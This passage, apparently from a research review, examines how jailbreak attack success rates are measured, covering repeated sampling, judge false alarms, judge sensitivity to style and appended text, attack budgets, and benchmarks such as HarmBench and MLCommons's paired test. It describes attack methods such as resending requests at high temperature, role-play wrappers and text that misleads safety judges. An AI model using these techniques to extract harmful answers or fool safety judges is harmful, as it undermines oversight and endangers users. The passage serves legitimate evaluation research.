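The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, and researchers estimate it from the number of successes on each request. If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 80% should break within 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 attempts missed the measured rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gave an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because this method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

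These predictions are specific to the judge used. With the letter-altering attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% using one judge and 88.0% using the other.

### Greedy decoding hides rare answers

Because greedy decoding shows only one answer per prompt, Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several under realistic settings and judging each one separately.

The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models on 100 requests with 49 combinations of settings and sampled 49 answers for each. The average single-trial ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Success became less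 likely for many requests, but for others the chance rose from almost zero to a small value, which is enough to make at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

Sending the same request many times is therefore a surprisingly strong attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without any changes. With one answer per request, none of the three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program they used, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. From their own informal reading, they estimated it at roughly 42%.

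Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model by sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. In an earlier study using those requests and a slightly different judge, the best of 17 attacks reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Many of the 160 requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% isn't a rate of dangerous answers. But the same flaw affects the scores of the 17 attacks, so a paper on a new attack should show that the attack beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

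### Small judging errors add up

Judges make mistakes too, and scoring more attempts per request raises the chance of at least one mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and these errors are independent. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to a request, the chance that the judge flags at least one is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The model's reported ASR would then be about 87%, even though it never gave a harmful answer.

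The worst case is when the judge's errors are independent across attempts. If the judge always makes the same mistake on the same 2% of requests, the false ASR stays at 2% however many attempts are made. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, since answers to the same request tend to be alike. Beyer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to separate single-trial from many-trial results, and to account for the judge's false-positive rate when they assess a many-trial attack.

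Even with one attempt, errors can distort a comparison. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true share of harmful answers, TPR for the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives an ASR of 46%. For the second, the rates are 90% and 30%, which gives an ASR of 60%. The ASRs differ even though the systems are equally safe and the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both.

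Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to 5,269,564 answers: HarmBench's classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, and StrongREJECT's, based on the much smaller Gemma 2B. The answers came from ten attacks on 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench prompts that don't involve copyright. StrongREJECT's judge gave lower attack success rates, consistent with its stricter definition. The gap between the judges was uneven, which could change rankings. It reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and it differed considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

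Scoring over many attempts may have widened these gaps. One of the attacks tried 200 candidate prompts per request. If one judge randomly flags just one more answer in every 1,000, it will mark up to an additional 18% of requests as broken after 200 attempts. The two judges may therefore disagree on far fewer individual answers than the 25-point gap suggests. The study had no human labels, so it can't establish which judge was more accurate.

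### How often are flagged answers harmful?

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, also published at ICML in 2026, supplies human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave to 100 HarmBench requests under five attacks. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside workers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

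The paper reports that people rated 1,437 of the answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, though it swaps the percentages printed next to these counts. StrongREJECT's judge had flagged all 6,642 as harmful, so it was right about only 22% of them. The raters counted partial compliance as harmful and didn't require the advice to work, so a stricter human standard can't explain the disagreement.

The paper then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, balanced so that half were harmful. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. But one judge had already flagged all of these answers, so the set lacked easy cases, above all plain refusals. The result therefore shows how judges perform on suspicious-looking answers, and it doesn't contradict the 90.7% agreement that Chao and colleagues measured on a broader mix. Suspicious-looking answers decide the ASR when an attack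 makes thousands of attempts and succeeds if a judge flags any one of them.

In the paper's main example, correcting for these errors moved the letter-altering attack from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. This probably lowers the ASR too much when requests have several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be real for the attack to succeed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

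It also offers ReliableBench, a subset of the 41 requests on which the judges were most often right. Their average accuracy on this subset was 70%, up from 57% on all requests according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. That is still poor, and it may be an overestimate if the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The subset is also small. With 41 prompts and one answer each, an unpaired comparison around an ASR of 50% can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more.

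### Style, length and the judge's instructions

Some judging errors come from how an answer is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles without changing their content. A person who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers each of four judges missed and the percentage of harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

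| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, as a story | Wrongly flagged, original | Wrongly flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The storytelling style made HarmBench's judge miss 12 more of the 50 harmful answers, an increase that is statistically significant on a paired test regardless of which individual verdicts changed. WildGuard missed five more, too few to be statistically significant. An attack that asks for fiction could therefore score too low with one judge and about right with another. Eiras and colleagues also showed that adding text designed to mislead a judge can make some judges classify every harmful answer as safe.

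Length has a similar effect. When they appended long harmless passages to the harmful answers, the share that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to as much as 94%. The passages changed the content as well as the length, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, it makes it plausible, as Chouldechova and colleagues suggest, that judging errors explain part of the link Mazeika and colleagues found between answer length and ASR.

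A length limit can also cut off the part of the answer that matters, such as a refusal that comes after the model has begun by agreeing. Some researchers limit how much text the model writes, and others limit how much of it the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole answer, up to the model's end-of-turn token, because that is what a user would see. HarmBench's fixed limit of 512 tokens makes scores easier to compare but may cut off later text.

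If the judge is a general-purpose language model, the wording of its instructions also affects the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same answers from six models to HarmBench's 400 text prompts. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. The least safe and safest models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped.

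Most of this instability seems to come from the 100 copyright prompts. Across the six models, the rate for those prompts moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Leaving them out, as Beyer and colleagues did in their comparison, would remove much of the problem. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is best, and other judge models may react differently.

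### Giving attacks equal effort

Beyer and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. If one attack reaches a 60% success rate in an hour and another reaches 70% in a day, neither is clearly better. If neither budget nor success rate is matched, the comparison is valid only when one attack does better on every measure.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure effort. Papers have used the number of requests to the tested model, computing time, the number of arithmetic operations and money. These measures can give different results. In the rewriting attack above, for instance, the tested model also rephrased the requests and checked for refusals, so limiting it to five answers didn't equalise the compute.

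The right measure depends on the attacker. Someone attacking a hosted model may want to send few requests, because the provider could notice hundreds of similar ones. Someone with a downloaded model doesn't have this problem and cares mostly about computing time.

A single budget can still favour one attack, as the crossing at 15 attempts shows. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends fixing the budgets before the test and reporting the ASR at each as a curve, so that nobody can pick the most favourable point afterwards. The attempts also have to differ, so repeating one prompt under greedy decoding is pointless. To check this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) proposes dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts and reporting the median.

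Papers should also define success over several attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed, to measure how reliable an attack is. With a 90% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give an ASR of almost 100% if one success is enough and 35% if all ten must succeed. Both definitions are acceptable, but readers need to know which one a paper used to interpret its ASR.

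Attacks have adjustable settings, and papers usually report the success rate for the best setting. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other settings of the same attack succeeded on prompts where the best one failed. A developer who fixes only the failures counted in the reported rate could therefore leave the model vulnerable on those prompts.

### Checking the judge

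Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from at least two popular judges, such as HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, with the exact set-up of each. Running the judges takes little compute compared with running the attacks, and packages such as JudgeZoo make it easier. A large gap between the judges' scores is a warning that the result depends on the choice of judge.

Agreement among judges is less informative, because they share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, and averaging their scores didn't bring the results close to the human ratings. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that panels of judges chosen for their resistance to superficial features were more reliable than individual judges, but still sensitive to those features.

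The second remedy is for people to check about 100 answers for every new attack or defence. Beyer and colleagues consider this manageable, and it can catch large errors like the one that exaggerated o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues propose reporting the judge's error rates separately for each tested model and attack. This matters in a case that Beyer and colleagues mention, where the judge raises more false alarms for models protected by a defence called circuit breakers than for undefended models, so the protected models look less safe than they are.

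Having people check a random sample of answers can support a single-trial score but hardly a many-trial one. If they read 100 random harmless answers and find that the judge flagged none, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts per request would falsely count 97% of requests as broken. For many-trial attacks, it is better to read the flagged answers. A benchmark with 100 requests has at most 100 reported successes per model, so a person can check at least one flagged answer for each. Also reading a sample of unflagged answers would show how many harmful ones the judge misses.

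Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view that researchers may be wrong to expect an objective measure, because language is ambiguous and no set of rules will cover every case. On this view, the best the field can do is keep refining its definitions and training judges to match them, as it already does, since no other method can score millions of answers.

That is a good argument for continuing to use automated judges, but they still need to be checked. A judge's verdicts can be useful without being final if readers know how often it errs on the answers being scored. Judges may also struggle to adapt to new definitions of safety. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges could learn from new information but rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their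 existing tendencies. A developer with unusual rules may therefore need to retrain a judge, since rewriting its instructions may not be enough.

Better judges also make older scores harder to compare with new ones. If researchers save every answer with the prompt that produced it, they can rescore the old answers with a new judge in a small fraction of the time it would take to rerun the attacks. Some of the saved answers will be dangerous, so researchers may have to share them only with other researchers on request.

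## What shared protocols have been proposed, and what does each fix?

A shared protocol can fix a choice for everyone or only require researchers to record what they chose. Using the same prompts, template and judge lets readers compare scores across papers directly. With only a record of each paper's choices, readers can see why scores might differ, but they can't rank the models without rerunning a test. The main proposals combine both approaches, and none fixes every choice that can change an attack success rate (ASR).

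HarmBench and JailbreakBench gave researchers common prompts and judges in 2024. *AdversariaLLM*, a safety-testing toolbox released in November 2025, focuses on correct code and complete records. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks so that a single program can run them all. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presents an industry test that sends each harmful request with and without an attack. Governments have mostly offered general advice, such as *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026).

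| Choice | HarmBench and JailbreakBench | *AdversariaLLM* | Fang and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | fixed public lists | user picks a dataset | AdvBench | 264 requests, plain and under 11 attacks | evaluator picks a benchmark and justifies it |
| Subset | HarmBench reserves 100 prompts for tuning | repeatable splits | set in a saved configuration | 24 requests per type of harm | separate prompts for tuning and final scores |
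| Template | fixed in JailbreakBench | corrected templates | shared formatting code | recorded, same with and without attack | check for mistakes |
| Numerical precision | left to the software | user must choose | no stated rule | as the hosting service supplies it | document what is known |
| Attack effort | not tracked in HarmBench | tracked in three ways | each attack keeps its own settings | no search during the test | outside its scope |
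| Judge | one standard judge each | 13 to choose from | GPT-4o | private group of models | check against human labels |
| Uncertainty | no required intervals | supports repeated sampling | no intervals | judge's error rates, no intervals | intervals and power analysis |
| Reporting | JailbreakBench asks for the attack prompts | all settings and tokens | settings, cost and answers | grades and pooled results | full logs and exact versions |

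### From common prompts to complete records

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench so that researchers could run different automated attacks on the same requests and score the answers with the same classifier. Chao and colleagues standardised more of the set-up in JailbreakBench, including system prompts and chat templates. They also asked anyone who submitted an attack to publish the prompts it produced, so that others could send them to the same model and check the score.

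These benchmarks let researchers use very different amounts of computing for the attacks they compared. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't set a limit either, but it measures each attack's computing by the number of times the model runs, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations. It also measures the search for an attack prompt separately from the sampling of answers to it. GCG does nearly all its work in the search, whereas an attack that sends many slightly altered requests does nearly all of it in the sampling.

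The toolbox includes 12 attacks and saves the token IDs of the complete input at every step, including the template and system prompt. Researchers can later check whether the date in a template changed between two runs, or whether an attack relied on tokens that no user could type. By default, it also scores the attack at each step of its search instead of only at the end, producing a curve of success against effort.

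A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier papers. It prints a warning if a user changes a judge's original set-up, for example by running its instructions on a different language model. The warning addresses a common source of confusion, since two papers can both use "the StrongREJECT rubric" but apply it with different models.

Two groups could use *AdversariaLLM* correctly and still publish ASRs that aren't comparable, because each chooses its own dataset, judge and number of attempts. But if both released their logs, a third group could rescore all the answers with one judge and compare them only on shared prompts. The toolbox runs only open models, and it doesn't yet directly support defences that work outside the model, such as programs that alter a request before it reaches the model. Commercial chatbots often have such defences, so for now the toolbox suits academic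 research better than product testing.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

New attacks appear faster than people can add them to a benchmark, so Fang and colleagues automated the work. One AI agent reads the paper describing an attack and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. Implementing an attack this way takes 28 minutes on average. Official code was available for 22 of the 30 attacks, and the agents rebuilt the other eight from the papers alone.

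The researchers then tested each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper, and subtracted the reported ASR from the new one. The mean difference was +0.26 percentage points. That sounds like almost perfect agreement, but positive and negative differences cancel in a signed mean. If one attack scores 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, their mean difference is zero. The mean absolute difference ignores the signs:

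$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_i|$$

$\Delta_i$ is the rebuilt ASR minus the reported ASR for attack $i$. Fang and colleagues give the mean absolute difference as 5.7 points. For three attacks, the differences in their results table don't match the ASRs printed beside them, and recalculating from the ASRs gives a mean of 5.9. The differences range from −16 to +20 points, with a standard deviation of about eight. Six of the 30 differences exceed ten points in either direction.

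| Attack | Reported ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0 | 88.0 | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0 | 64.4 | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0 | 90.0 | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9 | 72.4 | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8 | 80.0 | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0 | 56.0 | −16.0 |

Differences of this size can change a ranking. The original papers on PAIR and ReNeLLM both report results for GPT-4 on AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. PAIR scores slightly higher in those papers, at 62.0% against 58.9%, but ReNeLLM scores higher in the rebuilt versions, at 72.4% against 64.0%.

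Some of the spread is probably chance. Seventeen of the 30 rebuilt ASRs are multiples of two percentage points, which is what a test with 50 prompts would produce. If two groups each tested an attack with the average reported ASR of 84% on their own random 50 prompts, the gap between their results would have a standard deviation of about seven points. So the rebuilt code may be more faithful than the individual differences suggest, but these tests are too small to confirm that.

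The method also pushes the signed mean upwards. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its reported ASR, another AI agent tried to repair it, and the system kept the repaired version only if it scored at least as well. Attacks that overshot by more than ten points were not reviewed in this way. Without the repairs, the signed mean would have been between one and two points below zero, judging by the improvement Fang and colleagues report for the six repaired attacks. The repair agent also used the published ASR as its target, so if a bug had inflated the original result, the agent would have been working towards the inflated number.

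A smaller experiment gives better evidence about what papers need to publish. The agents rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the official code. The average ASR was about 66% without the code and 86% with it, while the original papers had reported 77%. For one attack, GTA, the code raised the ASR by almost 49 points. Most of the gain came from details such as default settings, retries and the required answer format. The five attacks weren't a random sample, since several were among those with the largest overshoots, but a 49-point gap is reason enough to treat published code as part of the protocol.

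Fang and colleagues put all 30 attacks in one program, so they could run them on ten models with the same dataset and judge. The attacks had an average ASR of 9% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and half of them never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, ASRs ranged from 0% to 94%. A paper that tested either model with two or three attacks could have reported almost any level of safety, depending on which attacks it used.

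This comparison is more reliable for models than for attacks. Every model was tested against the same 30 attacks, but each attack used the settings from its own paper. Some sent a single prompt, while others made repeated attempts or adjusted the prompt after each refusal, so the shared program doesn't meet Beyer and colleagues' requirement to hold either effort or success constant. It also relies on AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, and on a single judge that nobody checked against human labels for these attacks.

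### The same request with and without an attack

The industry consortium MLCommons began with AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 types of harm. It has more than 24,000 prompts for each supported language, divided into a public practice set and a hidden official set, and a group of judge models scores the answers. The prompts don't use jailbreaks, so a good grade shows only that a model handles plain requests well.

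The consortium's jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026, adds the attacks. The researchers send each harmful request, which they call a seed, to the model in its plain form. They then rewrite the same seed with each of several known attacks and send it again under the same settings. The same judge scores all the answers. The Resilience Gap is the drop in the share of safe answers:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \text{safe share without attack} - \text{safe share under attack}$$

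Pairing attacked requests with plain ones shows how much the attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers, which ASR alone does not. Suppose that two models each give unsafe answers to 20% of attacked requests, so their ASR is the same. If one also gives unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests, the attacks added nothing and its Resilience Gap is zero. If the other gives unsafe answers to only 2% of plain requests, the attacks account for most of its failures and its Resilience Gap is 18 points.

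The gap can mislead when read alone, because it is zero both for a model that answers every harmful request, attacked or not, and for one that refuses everything, including harmless questions. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety and resilience scores together with measures of capability, but the benchmark includes no harmless prompts for detecting overrefusal.

### How the 264 seeds were chosen

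The researchers ran about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate's public practice set on 12 models and kept only those for which the judge rated at least two models' answers unsafe. They ranked those prompts by how many models had answered safely and kept the top 75 for each type of harm. Two people then picked 24 from each 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. They left out specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, because AILuminate requires only a disclaimer there. The remaining 11 types of harm gave 264 seed prompts.

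The aim was to find requests that most models refuse but that can draw an unsafe answer. The ranking favours prompts that only just passed the filter, with two unsafe answers out of 12, and these are the most likely to have passed through judging errors. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to plain requests, a prompt that all 12 models answer safely has about a 12% chance of being flagged at least twice and passing the filter. With roughly 1,000 practice prompts for each type of harm, about 120 could pass by mistake, more than the 75 places available. The human reviewers could check that a request was clearly harmful, but this doesn't show that any model had complied with it.

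The filter also helps determine the baseline. A prompt with two unsafe answers out of 12 has an unsafe-answer rate of 17% among the models used for selection. The eight models in the final test gave unsafe answers to 11% of the plain seeds, but this doesn't estimate their rate on AILuminate as a whole, because the researchers selected the seeds partly by how models had answered them.

The researchers also selected models by an explicit rule. They ranked suitable open models by a month of Hugging Face downloads and took at most one per company in each of two size classes, which is harder to manipulate than a hand-picked list. They wanted ten models but lost two when their hosting company changed its offering shortly after the selection.

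Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack using about 15 other prompts, which they kept out of the final test. Beyer and colleagues want a dev split to provide this same separation between tuning and testing. Maple and colleagues had a similar rule for models but broke it once. They had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight tested models, to help write the prompts for one attack and to compare attack settings. They discovered part of this overlap only after the test and disclosed that it may have made Qwen's gap too high.

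### Results for eight open models

Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. These figures cover 11 attacks, because the researchers excluded a twelfth that their judge could not handle. Plain requests produced 192 answers for each type of harm (24 seeds × 8 models), so readers can convert the published percentages back into counts.

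| Type of harm | Unsafe answers to 192 plain requests | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, attacked (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56 | 16.67 | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65 | 17.85 | +14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85 | 20.45 | +11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29 | 16.87 | +9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21 | 14.78 | +9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06 | 22.66 | +8.60 |
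| Defamation | 22 | 11.46 | 19.74 | +8.29 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71 | 21.79 | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71 | 20.60 | +2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06 | 16.05 | +1.99 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

The attacks had the largest effect on requests that models normally refuse most reliably. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have more refusal behaviour to bypass on these requests. The rates under attack also all lie within eight points of each other, so the types of harm with the lowest baseline rates almost automatically show the largest increases.

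The average gap of 7.57 points comes almost entirely from the three smallest models, which averaged about 21 points. The five large models must therefore have averaged close to zero. Three of them (Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

A negative gap could mean that a model recognised the attack and refused, that it didn't understand a disguised request, or that the judge didn't understand a disguised answer. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. Disguising harmless requests in the same way could help. A model that answers these correctly has understood the disguise, while one that refuses them is probably reacting to the disguise itself.

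The apparent advantage of larger models depends on very few cases. The dividing line was 31 billion weights, and Gemma 4 31B, which has about that many, counted as large. Moving it to the smaller class would reduce that class's mean gap from about 21 points to less than 16.

Averaging over attacks hides another large difference. Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks, succeeded only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely more often than plain requests. Adding another weak attack to the benchmark would therefore shrink the Resilience Gap without making any model safer. Someone who wanted a harmful answer would choose the strongest attack or try several, so the average understates the threat. RobustBench, the image-recognition leaderboard, counts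 a picture as misclassified if any attack in its sequence succeeds. Counting the same way here would be closer to the real threat, although it would also give the judge 11 chances per request to raise a false alarm.

### What 24 requests can support

The baseline has 24 answers per model for each type of harm. If all 24 are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of unsafe answers still extends to 14%. If two models' rates are centred on 50%, they would have to differ by about 37 percentage points for a test of this size to detect the difference with 80% power. Maple and colleagues don't publish results at this level, partly because they can't yet attach proper margins of error.

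The 192 answers pooled from the eight models concern only 24 requests, so they give less precision than answers to 192 different requests would. The precision of a gap depends on how much the effect of the attacks varies between requests, which the published results don't show. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the margin of error for each type of harm would be about eight points either way. The gaps for violent crimes and weapons would then be clearly above zero, but it would be unclear which was larger. The gaps for hate, privacy, self-harm and sexual content would be compatible with no effect.

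Under the same assumption, all 264 seeds would give a margin of about 2.4 points, so the overall rise of 7.57 points is unlikely to depend on which seeds the researchers picked. It could still depend on the models, the attacks and the judge.

### A judge with a high rate of false alarms

The judge first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harm as acceptable and one for giving practical help. For most types of harm, an answer counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale. An answer that endorses violence without explaining how to commit it can thus be unsafe. It would probably not count as a successful jailbreak under the StrongREJECT rubric, which requires specific and convincing help.

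Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human labels for 859 answers. The judge rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, but only one person labelled each of the rest.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's main results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe on average, even for a model that never gives an unsafe one, but the benchmark's reported rate under attack is only 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the main test than among the labelled answers, perhaps because the main test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Its error rate there is unknown, so readers can't use the published rates to correct the results.

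Pairing removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common with and without an attack. Maple and colleagues report that answers to attacked prompts are harder to judge. Suppose a model always answers safely, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers to plain requests and 12% of its answers to attacked ones. The judge's errors alone would then produce a measured gap of seven points, about the size of the published average.

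The benchmark also grades each model on its rate of unsafe answers divided by that of a reference model. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". Maple and colleagues hope this comparison will offset errors common to all models. But false alarms push the ratio towards 1. If the true rates are 6% for a model and 2% for the reference, the ratio is 3, which should earn "Poor". If the judge also flags 10% of safe answers from both, the measured rates become 15.4% and 11.8%, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the grade becomes "Good".

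The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. For plain requests, a model can meet this only by answering all 264 safely, and even then its true rate could be as high as 1.4%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,700 plain requests, all answered safely.

Results from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. The gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5, released in October 2025, to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. They describe version 1.0 as a design study, meant to show which parts of the process add the most noise, and plan a better judge and more human labels for version 1.1. On the evidence so far, the paired design is worth copying, but the scores aren't yet a sound basis for choosing between models.

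### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Comments closed on 31 March. In early December 2026, NIST's list of recent AI work included later publications but no final version of AI 800-2.

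The draft focuses on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. It recommends statistical analysis of uncertainty and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual prompts, which would make paired tests possible. It also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Following this advice would fix several of the reporting problems that Beyer and colleagues describe, but safety researchers would still have to choose the prompts, the attacks and the judge.

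Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that consistency is worth measuring in its own right. If a model fails on the same few tasks every time, its developer can work on those tasks, whereas a model that fails on different tasks each time is much harder to fix or trust. The evidence comes from AI agents, but the distinction also applies to refusals.

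Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), moves further away from a common test. It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own needs. That makes sense for a hospital or a bank with a specific use in mind, but two organisations that follow the method will normally end up with different tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators covers many of the technical problems in the earlier sections. It advises evaluators to use power analysis to choose the number of test items, report standard errors or intervals, check automated judges against human labels, and keep complete logs with the model version,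 provider, settings and exact code. It also warns that compressed weights, faulty chat templates and bugs in inference engines can change a model's behaviour without noticeably changing its average score.

However, the guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing (trying to make a model misbehave), including automated refusal tests. It therefore has no rules for matching the effort of two attacks or counting repeated attempts. It also excludes tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Safety researchers can use its general advice on statistics and records, but they can't cite it as a protocol for measuring ASR.

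Some of the Network's advice would need adjusting for safety benchmarks. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On JailbreakBench, that would leave 20 to 30 harmful requests for the headline result. The Network adds in a footnote that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, which is the more useful rule for safety tests. It also leaves open whether using cheaper versions of a test counts as good practice. Beyer and colleagues try to answer that question with predefined dev splits.

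The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings used to generate answers may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. The same reasoning could apply to attacks. Using the same attack prompts for every model is consistent, but the prompts may be badly suited to some models. Adapting the attack to each model tests its weaknesses more fairly, but the protocol then has to fix the attacker's budget instead of the prompts.

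MLCommons took part in a joint contribution to ISO/IEC 42119-8, an AI testing project of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. According to Maple and colleagues, the contribution was about responsible disclosure, or how much evaluators should reveal about the weaknesses they find. The contribution would not by itself make two teams use the same prompts or judge.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes beyond general advice and includes requirements for how developers test their models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science summarises these as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as a missing token in the template. It has external validity if the result also holds under real conditions of use,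 and it is reproducible if others can obtain the same result. Two developers could meet all three requirements with different prompts, attacks and judges, and a regulator still couldn't tell from their attack success rates which model was safer.

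## Have researchers and developers adopted shared protocols?

A paper can adopt a benchmark such as HarmBench by citing it, testing some of its prompts, or following its whole procedure, which includes the complete test set, a limit of 512 tokens per answer and HarmBench's own classifier as judge. Only following the whole procedure makes the paper's attack success rate (ASR) comparable with other HarmBench results, but all three add equally to HarmBench's citation count. Public prompts are widely used, but whole protocols seem to be rarely followed except where one organisation runs all the tests itself.

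### Attacks in purpose-built code

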